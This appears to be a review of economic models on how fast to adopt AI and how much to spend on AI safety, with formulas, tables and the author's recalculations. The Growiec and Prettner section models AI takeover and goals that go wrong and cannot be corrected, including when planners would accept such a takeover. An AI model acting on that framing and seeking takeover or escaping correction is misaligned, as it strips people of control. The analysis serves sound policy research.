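Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that waiting only gives people time to find out whether AI is harmful and does not make it safer. Their planner chooses when each sector switches from an old technology to a new one that improves faster.

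The new technology may lead to a "disaster", in which it turns out to have many harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. The disaster need not be an existential catastrophe, and the economy carries on afterwards. Sectors that have not yet adopted the technology escape the damage. Each sector that has adopted it switches back if it can, but with probability η it is stuck with the technology and the damage permanently.

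People initially assign a probability μ to a disaster coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, μ falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3% after 40 (calculated).

In their numerical example, a sector should adopt the new technology once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

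Q_O and Q_N are the sector's output with the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are how fast each technology improves. The damage in a disaster is d times the sector's output with the new technology, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector can't switch back. The bracket adds up what the sector would then lose forever, which is its old output and any damage beyond its new output.

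Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4%, g_O at 2% and η at 50%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They chose the 20% starting belief by doubling the median 10% existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises growth to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. The sectors with the least to lose go first, and the most dangerous ones wait until a disaster has become very unlikely. The slow start also reflects an assumption that has nothing to do with danger. The two technologies begin equally productive, so at first adopting the new one gains nothing. If AI started out 20% more productive, the first sectors would adopt it after 3 years instead of 18 in the slower-growth case. Full adoption would come after 35 years instead of 43, so most of the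 overall delay would remain. (These dates are calculated from the formula.)

The delay requires irreversibility. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, the right side would disappear, and every sector would adopt AI as soon as it was more productive. With η at 10% instead of 50%, full adoption would take a calculated 22 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner cares only about expected output minus damage, so the delay does not depend on risk aversion. The planner waits because a sector can always adopt later but can't always switch back.

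### Why a better technology can deserve slower adoption

In their example, the faster-growing technology takes longer to spread. The formula gives these dates:

| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted | All have adopted, if firms decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 18 years | 35 years | 43 years | 31 years |
| 3.8% a year | 9 years | 48 years | 59 years | 40 years |

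Faster growth brings the first adoption forward, because the new technology becomes usefully better than the old one sooner, but it delays adoption in the more dangerous sectors. Damage is proportional to the technology's power, so a sector that gets stuck with it suffers harm that grows as fast as the technology does. At a discount rate of 4%, annual damage that starts at $1 has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows at 3.8%.

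The benefits of AI grow as fast as the potential damage, but waiting a year gives up only one year of benefits, while adopting too early can cause permanent damage. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the future becomes so valuable that avoiding permanent damage matters far more than the benefits lost to a short delay, and the recommended level of adoption falls towards zero.

The result holds only if damage exceeds the sector's entire output with the new technology. When damage is smaller than output, even a sector stuck with the new technology gains in the long run, and faster growth speeds up adoption. The abstract of Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper did not mention this condition, but the published abstract says that damages must be "large".

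The model also doesn't work at the growth rates that Jones considers. Its planner values every extra dollar equally, so growth has to stay below the discount rate, or the value of the future becomes infinite. AI growth of 10% would need a discount rate above 10%. In the faster case, a gap of only 0.2 percentage points between discounting and growth produces the multiplier of 500, so the 59 years shouldn't be taken as an estimate. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that risk aversion would have a first-order effect and leave it for later work.

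The last column of the table shows what happens when firms bear only part of the damage they cause. In this example, where a disaster would cause damage of four times a sector's output, a firm expects to bear only twice its own output, and the most dangerous sectors adopt AI 12 to 19 years too early. A tax on using AI could correct this if it equalled the expected damage to everyone else. A single tax rate for all sectors would slow adoption but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt. That order matters if the sectors most harmful to society are the ones where firms expect to bear the least damage themselves. In that case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a disaster looks unlikely.

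### Does learning come from time or from use?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's harms at the same speed whether every sector uses AI or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this assumption "lab learning" and shows that replacing it with learning from use can reverse the model's recommendation.

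Gans's model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of adoption and, if it is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially puts the probability of harm at μ. When learning comes from use and AI is harmful, the planner finds out during the first period with a probability equal to the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing if nobody uses AI.

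Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, the planner adopts AI fully if the probability of harm is below 25% and otherwise rejects it. If learning comes from use and adoption is reversible, the limit becomes

μ < (1 + w)b/(d + wb)

where w is the weight on the second period. This gives 39%, so the planner will accept an expected loss in the first period in order to find out whether AI is harmful. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expression for welfare implies a plus.)

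The next table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period, given the same numbers. The lab has a 50% chance of exposing a harmful AI.

| How people learn | Can adoption be reversed? | Adoption at 20% probability of harm | Adoption at 27% probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 69% | 45% |
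| In a lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a lab | No | 0% | 0% |

If an irreversible AI has a 20% probability of causing harm and people can study it in a lab, it should stay there for the first period. If people can learn about it only by using it, more than two-thirds of the economy should adopt it immediately. Learning from use also leads a more pessimistic planner, who puts the probability of harm at 27%, to adopt an AI they would otherwise reject.

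When adoption is reversible, neither kind of learning gives a planner who would otherwise adopt AI a reason to delay. Gans's case for delay therefore depends on irreversibility, as Acemoglu and Lensman's does. But in Acemoglu and Lensman's model irreversibility is enough to delay adoption in dangerous sectors for decades, while in Gans's model with learning from use it leads only to partial adoption.

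Gans thinks lab tests suit products that behave the same way in the lab and in the world, such as drugs and building materials, but work less well when harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. The 2025 version of Gans's paper, published in *Economic Policy*, keeps the conclusion that learning from use generally favours faster adoption.

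Gans's conclusion doesn't carry over to existential catastrophe. He is writing about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, where society can observe the harm and respond, but nobody would be left to respond to extinction. In his model, limiting adoption also limits the damage, whereas a single uncontrolled system might kill everyone. People can still learn about extreme risks from accidents and near misses as they use AI, but only if a survivable incident comes before the catastrophe.

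Lab learning has the opposite problem. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, 40 years without a disaster count as evidence of safety even if nobody used AI during that time. But they would be no evidence of safety for an AI that becomes dangerous only when people deploy it.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that society can learn about a technology both by developing it further, which may be impossible to undo, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Holding back today is valuable because it keeps open the option of stopping tomorrow, so this argument for restraint would also fail if people could reverse the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit that adapts as evidence comes in. It performs well whichever way firms learn, so a regulator doesn't have to settle Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman first.

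They also think that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems did not cause significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. This is a good example of learning from use, but it is weaker evidence about extinction risk, because an AI with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would also cause none nine times out of ten.

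### Pacing with a deadline

The newest models study delays of months rather than decades. Gan considers a regulator who wants to limit both the risk of catastrophe per month and how late each advance in AI can arrive. Gan allows a delay of 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

In this model, a lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. Operating an AI system creates state risk, and moving to a more capable one creates transition risk. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both.

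The main scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure from an AI Futures Project worked example, not a measurement. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be 57 times the monthly ceiling, so the lab would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If the lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months for everything, so the lab cannot meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

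That is only a minimum, because the lab also has to develop the AI. In Gan's solution, "learn-then-replay", the lab first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. The delay reduces the share of computing power needed for the second stage, because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. A lab that starts a year late can make the same progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use some of the rest for more safety research.

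The results depend on how productive safety research turns out to be:

- If it is as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest version of learn-then-replay spends 7.5 months on safety first and costs customers 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years.
- If it is only just productive enough for learn-then-replay to keep both promises, a version that puts all spare computing power into safety costs 13% of that value. Customers lose all of the value of the first two years, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

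Gan doesn't convert the lost services and the lower risk into a common measure of welfare, so his model has no risk cutoff to compare with Jones's. With the risk at 75%, most of the planners in earlier sections would probably give up the services to lower it. His assumption about how well safety research works is harder to assess, because nobody has measured how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the research achieved nothing, a pause would only postpone the transition risk and add months of state risk.

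A later pause may produce more useful research because researchers can study more capable systems. But it leaves the earlier months unprotected and can't undo a breach of the ceiling that has already happened.

Two other papers from 2026 show how much these models depend on judgement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and *Agreements Have a Clock* both set the value of a pause by assuming that it would bring the risk to 40%. That figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a different policy, which requires developers to make a case that their systems are safe. Both papers acknowledge that applying it to a pause is an assumption. Their models can therefore help compare pauses of different lengths and dates, but they provide no independent evidence that pausing works.

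*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also assumes that adding computing power to safety research has sharply diminishing returns. If a lab went from using 5% of its computing power for safety research, as in Gan's scenario, to using all of it, that research would go only 2.7 times as fast (calculated from the paper's formula). Under this assumption, extra computing power is a poor substitute for extra time.

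The value of a pause also depends on how fast AI would otherwise advance. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the modeled advances take 18 months at full speed, and a pause by the leading developer leaves a risk of 29%. If the same advances take 36 months, the best pause starts almost 15 months in and leaves a risk of 49%. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model don't rule out the slower case. Their median estimates for this stretch of progress range from 9 to 18 months, but they also give a 10% chance of it taking at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast.

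## Why do models that take AI as given call for large safety spending?

Planners in the delay models gain safety by delaying AI, whereas the planner in Jones's 2025 paper can gain it only by spending money. AI is coming whatever this planner does, so the only decision is how much of each year's income to spend on making a catastrophe less likely.

Jones took the idea from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In 2020, he and two co-authors calculated that people would give up 28% of GDP to avoid all the pandemic's deaths. The equations and results below come from his March 2025 working paper, which later became a book chapter.

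### Effectiveness, risk and the value of life

The planner has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. After T years, usually ten, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The planner maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where V is the value of the life that survivors have left, and β discounts it because it lies T years away. At the best level of spending, an extra dollar is worth as much to consumers as it is in the safety budget:

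u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)·c gives a formula for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)·c)

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Optimal spending therefore depends on the product of the spending's effectiveness (η), the risk, and the value of life.

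To estimate roughly how much to spend on safety, Jones divides a $10 million value of life by annual consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180. He assumes a 1% risk and sets η at 0.01, so that spending 1% more would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.9999%. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8% of GDP.

### How a 1% risk leads to 15.8% of GDP

The full model needs a curve that links spending to risk:

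δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without safety spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses α based on ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on safety.

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both a half, so a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Utility curvature is 2, and future people have no weight. A typical 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives, which, with discounting, lowers the value of remaining life from 180 years of consumption to about 120. Jones then varies one assumption at a time:

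| Assumption | Share of GDP spent each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
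| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The planner spends less than the baseline amount if safety spending is ineffective, because it achieves too little, and also if it is very effective, because a smaller budget achieves most of the risk reduction.

Jones also runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The planner spends an average of 8.1% of GDP a year. It spends at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and nothing in almost all the rest.

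Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. This happens, approximately, when

ξT × WTP < 1

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is what removing all of the removable risk would be worth, in years of GDP. In the baseline it is 0.5% × 120, or 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Dividing either φ or ξ by five would bring it below 1, and so would an initial risk of 0.1%. The runs with no spending therefore combine a low risk with money that does little to reduce it.

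### Ten years of spending for the price of one

These results seem to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth 0.4 of a year's GDP if a life is worth 120 years of consumption, so the planner spends four times what the safety is worth. This happens because the model's risk reduction is based on ten years of spending, but its cost is based on only one.

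Jones avoids the problem in the informal argument that opens his paper. He values removing a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person, and spreads that sum over two decades to get about 5% of GDP a year.

Charging the planner for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Spending then falls to zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table. By a rough estimate, it also falls to zero in more than four-fifths of the random runs. Large budgets return at higher risks. The corrected model recommends 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. (These are all calculations from the paper's formulas.)

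Jones chose a 1% risk to be conservative, but the median answers in the survey of AI researchers he cites are 5% and 10%. So his conclusion can still hold after the correction, but only if the risk is at least a few per cent or safety spending works better than he assumes.

### Is AI worth the risk and the spending?

A planner can consistently accept a 1% risk from AI and spend heavily to reduce it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner accepts any risk below 4.9% if γ = 2 and AI doesn't lengthen lives, so a 1% risk is acceptable. The planner in the 2025 paper, facing the same 1% risk, spends 15.8% of GDP on safety.

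Both can be right because, on the earlier paper's numbers, AI is worth launching at a 1% risk and worth more at 0.5%. Welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 if AI goes well. Launching at a 1% risk gives 338, a gain of 13, and halving the risk would add another 1.7. With γ = 2, a unit of welfare is worth one year of today's consumption, so people would pay up to 1.7 years' consumption for the safer launch (calculated from these figures).

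Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, formulates both papers as a single problem in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* A planner chooses an action, such as using AI or investing in safety, that affects both the chance of catastrophe and how well people live.

At higher risks, such as 10%, the two recommendations differ. The earlier planner would refuse AI, while the later one can't refuse it and spends more on safety instead. The later planner can't wait either, because Jones fixes the date of the danger in advance. So the fact that the paper doesn't recommend a pause isn't evidence against one.

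It may not be possible to spend on safety without affecting the pace of AI. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect AI development. In *i think we will be ok*, Gans argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, though he expects nobody to do so because AI is too valuable. In slides from August 2025, Jones himself lists slowing down as a possible way to reduce the risk.

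If they are right, the safety budget is partly output lost to a slowdown, much like the cost of Covid restrictions. But a slowdown would also change when the danger arrives and what people earn in the meantime. The 2025 model holds both constant, so the delay models are better suited to studying a slowdown.

### What changes when the planner can refuse

Growiec and Prettner study both decisions in one paper on transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

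In their account, explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. Four probabilities determine the outcome: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which start out right later go wrong and can't be corrected (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

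p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. But a planner deciding whether to allow a takeover needs to know the risk once a takeover has happened, which is 75%. In another of Growiec and Prettner's examples, p(doom) is 15% but the risk after takeover is only 19%. (Both risks after takeover are calculations.) Two people who quote a similar p(doom) can therefore disagree strongly about whether to allow a takeover.

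The planner's utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence minimum. Refusal wins when welfare without a takeover, at 1.75% growth, exceeds expected welfare with one. These are the limits at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate:

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable risk of extinction after 50 years |
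|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any short of certainty | 20 years after takeover | Any |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | Any |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | None |

The last column adds a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, which is more than the planner with γ = 2 will accept. Growiec and Prettner also try a hazard that keeps rising as the economy grows. The planner with γ of 1.5 or 2 then refuses unless growth has almost no effect on the hazard.

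With γ = 1, the planner would agree to the certain death of everyone in 42 years, because utility has no ceiling and consumption would have grown about 300,000-fold by then (a calculation). The planner's refusals at higher γ are also hard to accept, because they depend on valuing a year of life at many years of consumption, about 430 when γ is 1.5, for example.

The refusals also depend on what a takeover is compared with. Growiec and Prettner assume that a world without a takeover faces no other extinction risk, the kind of safe baseline that Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to. Growiec and Prettner reply that natural hazards alone would probably leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years. They say nuclear and biological weapons might reduce that by a factor of ten or a hundred, whereas AI that nobody has shown to be safe would probably leave only decades. The figure for AI is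 their judgement, not a result of their model. On the other hand, they say that transformative AI would raise growth somewhat even without a takeover, but they leave this out of the comparison. Including it would strengthen the case for refusing a takeover.

When AI cannot be refused, the sums worth spending on safety become enormous. With γ = 1, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Rapid growth again explains this. If consumption grows 30% a year, losing 87.5% of it puts people only seven years behind where they would otherwise have been (calculated from these figures), although they would start out living on an eighth of what they have now.

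Growiec and Prettner also make the misleading claim that even someone with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low p(doom) should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption a year. They report his estimate as below 0.01%, but their calculation uses a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later.

They conclude from these figures that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the figures are the most a planner would pay to remove the whole risk, and the model doesn't include any way of removing it. In the same way, people might give up most of their income for a cure for ageing, but a government couldn't work out from that alone how much to spend on looking for one.

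### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* comes closer to proposing a budget because it considers particular measures that governments could fund. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, even if future generations count for nothing.

Shulman and Thornley start with Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Since up to four people in nine might survive such a catastrophe, an American's risk of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%. They estimate that this is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

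Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper cited their estimate that $400 billion would cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If Americans paid all of it, each would pay about $1,200. Each person's risk of death would fall by about 0.056 percentage points, which works out to a benefit of $5,600 at $10 million per life. The spending easily passes this cost-benefit test, which doesn't require a growth model or a choice of γ.

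Shulman and Thornley first list better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and tools for detecting engineered pathogens. It is fairly clear how these would save lives in a pandemic. For AI, they call for cautious deployment and much more research on making systems follow human intentions, and they describe their risk estimates for AI as more speculative than those for the other two dangers they consider. The average return on spending across all three dangers could overstate the return for AI alone.

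### How much safety does $100 billion buy?

The effectiveness of safety spending is the weakest input in all of these models. Jones offers no data on it, but calls his value of 0.01 for η plausible and otherwise relies on testing wide ranges. In the random runs, the removable share of the risk ranges from 0% to 100%, and the fraction of that share removed by spending a year's GDP ranges from 0% to 99%, with all values equally likely.

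These ranges nearly rule out the possibility that safety research hardly works, because they leave only a 1% chance that spending a year's GDP would remove less than 1% of the removable risk. But they may understate what small budgets can achieve. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would remove about 0.4% of the risk, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to remove at least 5%. By calculation, only the most favourable combinations of values in his ranges allow for an effect that large.

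A break-even test doesn't require choosing a curve. In his slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, which is a third of 1% of GDP, or about $300 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending breaks even when it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. By calculation, his baseline implies a reduction of only about 0.001 points, which is too small, while Shulman and Thornley's estimate implies about 0.014 points, which is more than enough. Nobody has measured the effect of AI safety spending well enough to say which figure is closer to the truth.

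The result also depends on the value placed on a life. According to Gans, the economist Judith Chevalier inferred a value closer to $750,000 from what society spends on preventing asteroid impacts. The break-even reduction would then rise to 0.04 points, and the spending would not break even on either estimate. But society may be spending too little on asteroids, in which case that spending is weak evidence of what lives are worth.

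In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is easier to defend than 15.8% of GDP. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since then, but a budget near that size could increase many times over and still be below $100 billion, and the first increases would probably fund the most promising work.

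## Does counting future generations reverse the recommendations?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, caring more about the future can raise the one-time extinction risk that a planner accepts from 30% to 91%, even though counting future generations makes extinction a greater loss and so ought to favour caution. The case for safety spending doesn't depend on counting them.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

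The best-known argument for caution on behalf of future people, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), starts with an argument for speed. It estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars, and if each supported 10^10 people, the total would be 10^23. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. The loss would be larger if simulated people were counted. Each star could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10^17, so the supercluster could hold 10^38 minds, and each second of delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives.

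Extinction would permanently lose the same lives that seem to justify the fastest possible progress. The size of the population cancels out, as it does in Jones's first model, so only lengths of time matter. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasts one billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority.

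The 10 million years is an exchange rate and doesn't tell anyone how long to wait. It assumes that nothing else could destroy humanity during the delay, and that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it. Suppose a delay would cut the risk of launching AI from 20% to 19%. If other dangers carry an annual hazard of 0.1%, the delay is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 12 years. If there are no other dangers but the planner discounts the future at 1% a year, the limit is about 15 months. (Both limits are calculations.)

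Bostrom's 2026 paper, which counts only existing people, often recommends launching soon even when the risk is high. He had already sketched the reasoning in 2003. If nobody then alive would live to see the universe settled, extinction would mean that about six billion people each lost about 40 years of life. Bostrom considered that a large disaster, but comparable to world poverty or disease. He also thought it unwise to put the chance of a breakthrough that kept some of them alive long enough to see it below 1%. Their gains could be so large that a planner who counted only existing people would have to balance deaths from old age against the risk of extinction, and would put more emphasis on speed.

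Bostrom's definition of the person-affecting view was slightly wider in 2003, when it also included people who will exist later. He argued in a footnote that this changes little, because almost any major decision affects which people are born and therefore can make few future people better or worse off. His 2003 and 2026 papers are therefore compatible. But a planner who counts only humanity's survival, like Binder's, waits much longer to launch than Bostrom's 2026 planner.

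### One more generation in the safety budget

In Jones's spending model, counting future people can only favour caution, because the planner can't refuse AI or change its date. Jones tries adding one future generation the size of the current population. He values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, who has about half as long left to live. This roughly triples the loss from a catastrophe, and optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year. Across his 10 million runs with random inputs, average spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33% to 15%.

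At a 1% risk, charging the planner for all ten years of spending reduces the baseline budget to zero, but a planner who counted the extra generation would still spend about 5% of GDP a year on safety (calculated from the model's formulas).

### Why a lower discount rate works in both directions

Jones's planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* already counts people who have not been born, but discounts their welfare. To give them more weight, Jones lowers the effective discount rate without AI (the ordinary rate minus population growth) from 2% a year to 0.55%. The table gives his risk cutoffs for an AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption:

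| γ | Death rate stays at 1%: usual discounting | Death rate stays at 1%: low discounting | Death rate halves: usual discounting | Death rate halves: low discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff falls, because AI only brings people to the utility ceiling sooner, whereas extinction is permanent. With γ = 2 and the lower discount rate, welfare is 1,273 (7/0.0055) with AI and 1,233 without it, so AI makes the future only about 3% better. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate does.

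If AI halves the death rate and the birth rate stays constant, the cutoff rises because annual population growth increases by half a percentage point, which lowers the effective discount rate with AI to 0.05%. Welfare with AI is then 7/0.0005, or 14,000, about 11 times welfare without it, so a planner roughly breaks even at a 91% chance of losing everything.

The 91% cutoff depends heavily on the exact discount rate. Jones sets ρ − b, the discount rate minus the birth rate, to −0.45% to keep total welfare finite. The calculated cutoff would be 52% at zero, 84% at −0.4% and 100% at −0.5%. Jones's value is therefore very close to the point where welfare with AI becomes infinite and any gamble short of certain extinction becomes acceptable.

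### Longer lives or more people?

Jones defends his constant birth rate with an example in which lifespans double. The population doubles too, so the example can't separate the value of longer lives from the value of more people. If births halved when lifespans doubled, the population would stay the same. Since consumption doesn't change in the example, the acceptable risk would then be zero instead of 50%.

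The same test works in his main model. A constant birth rate means that people who live twice as long have twice as many children. Suppose instead that they have the same number, spread over twice as many years. If the birth rate was 1%, it falls to 0.5%, which exactly offsets the fall in deaths. Population growth is then the same with AI as without it, and so is the effective discount rate, 0.55%. Jones's formula gives

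δ* = 1/7 × 0.55/(0.55 + 2) = 3.1%

which is the cutoff for an AI that doesn't lengthen lives at all. Doubling everyone's lifespan has added nothing.

The result follows from how the planner adds up welfare, although it seems absurd. The total is the same whether one person lives for 200 years or two people live for 100 years each, one after the other, because the same number of people are alive and equally well off at every date. In the model, a death counts as a loss only for the years of life it removes.

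A person-affecting planner would still value the longer lives, because a second century would benefit someone alive today, and a stranger living that century instead wouldn't make up for the loss. Jones doesn't calculate a person-affecting cutoff, but his formula can provide one if the planner ignores births and counts existing people until they die. The next table uses γ = 2, an initial birth rate of 1% and an ordinary discount rate of 0.55%, which match his low-discounting case. The 91.2% and the first 3.1% are Jones's figures, and the rest were calculated for this report.

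| What AI changes besides consumption | Cutoff if everyone counts | Cutoff if only existing people count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Death rate halves, birth rate stays at 1% | 91.2% | 36.5% |
| Death rate halves, birth rate falls to 0.5% | 3.1% | 36.5% |

Counting future people makes the planner much bolder in the second row and more cautious in the other two. The difference between 91.2% and 3.1% comes entirely from the birth rate, which public debate about AI risk rarely mentions. Nobody knows how many children people would have if they lived for 200 years. Birth rates have generally fallen as countries have become richer and healthier, which makes the second row harder to believe than the third.

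### What if AI changes the birth rate too?

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) took Jones's model in the opposite direction. harsimony thought it silly to assume that an AI that could double lifespans and create infinite growth would leave the birth rate unchanged. Population could grow even faster if simulated humans or AI systems counted morally. The modified model therefore drops the separate birth and death rates and lets AI change population growth directly. Its planner is a total utilitarian, who tries to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare.

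If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, this planner accepts up to a 52% risk of extinction, compared with 30% in Jones's original. The extra people justify the gamble even if nobody lives longer. This maximum rises linearly with population growth and reaches 100% when population growth equals the discount rate. harsimony was uncomfortable with this, because a society that kept taking such risks would eventually destroy itself. After five gambles at 52%, its chance of survival would be about 2.5% (0.48⁵).

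To make the planner more careful, harsimony tried two ways of giving each additional person less weight. In the first, the value of a population is the logarithm of its size, by analogy with the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that avoids ruin. This lowers the accepted risk to 36%. In the second, the value of a population has a ceiling, like utility in Jones's model when γ is above 1, and the accepted risk falls to 8%.

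The logarithmic version has a flaw. To simplify the algebra, harsimony sets today's population to 1, on the grounds that shifting a utility function makes no difference. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value of extinction, so the planner has nothing to lose except future growth. With these growth rates, the published formula gives an accepted risk of more than 50% for any γ above 1, so it can't be the source of the 36%. Using the logarithm of eight billion instead brings the accepted risk down to about 10%. (This assumes γ = 2 and a discount rate of 3%, and is a calculation.)

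The version with a ceiling avoids this problem because it uses today's population. Eight billion people are already so close to the ceiling that further population growth hardly matters. The 8% is therefore roughly the risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption alone.

harsimony compared the four results with a median estimate of 25% for the risk from AI, taken from a list of published guesses, and suggested that the planner would go ahead in most of the models. With the logarithmic version corrected, the planner would go ahead in two of the four. Those are the two in which an extra person always adds the same amount, however many people already exist.

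### Does accepting a high risk mean hurrying?

A reader of *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* asked why people who discount the future less should accept more risk from AI. In Jones's model, they do so only if AI permanently speeds up population growth, and only because refusing AI means never having it. The planner accepts a 91% risk to avoid losing the larger population forever, but a delay of a few years wouldn't cause that loss.

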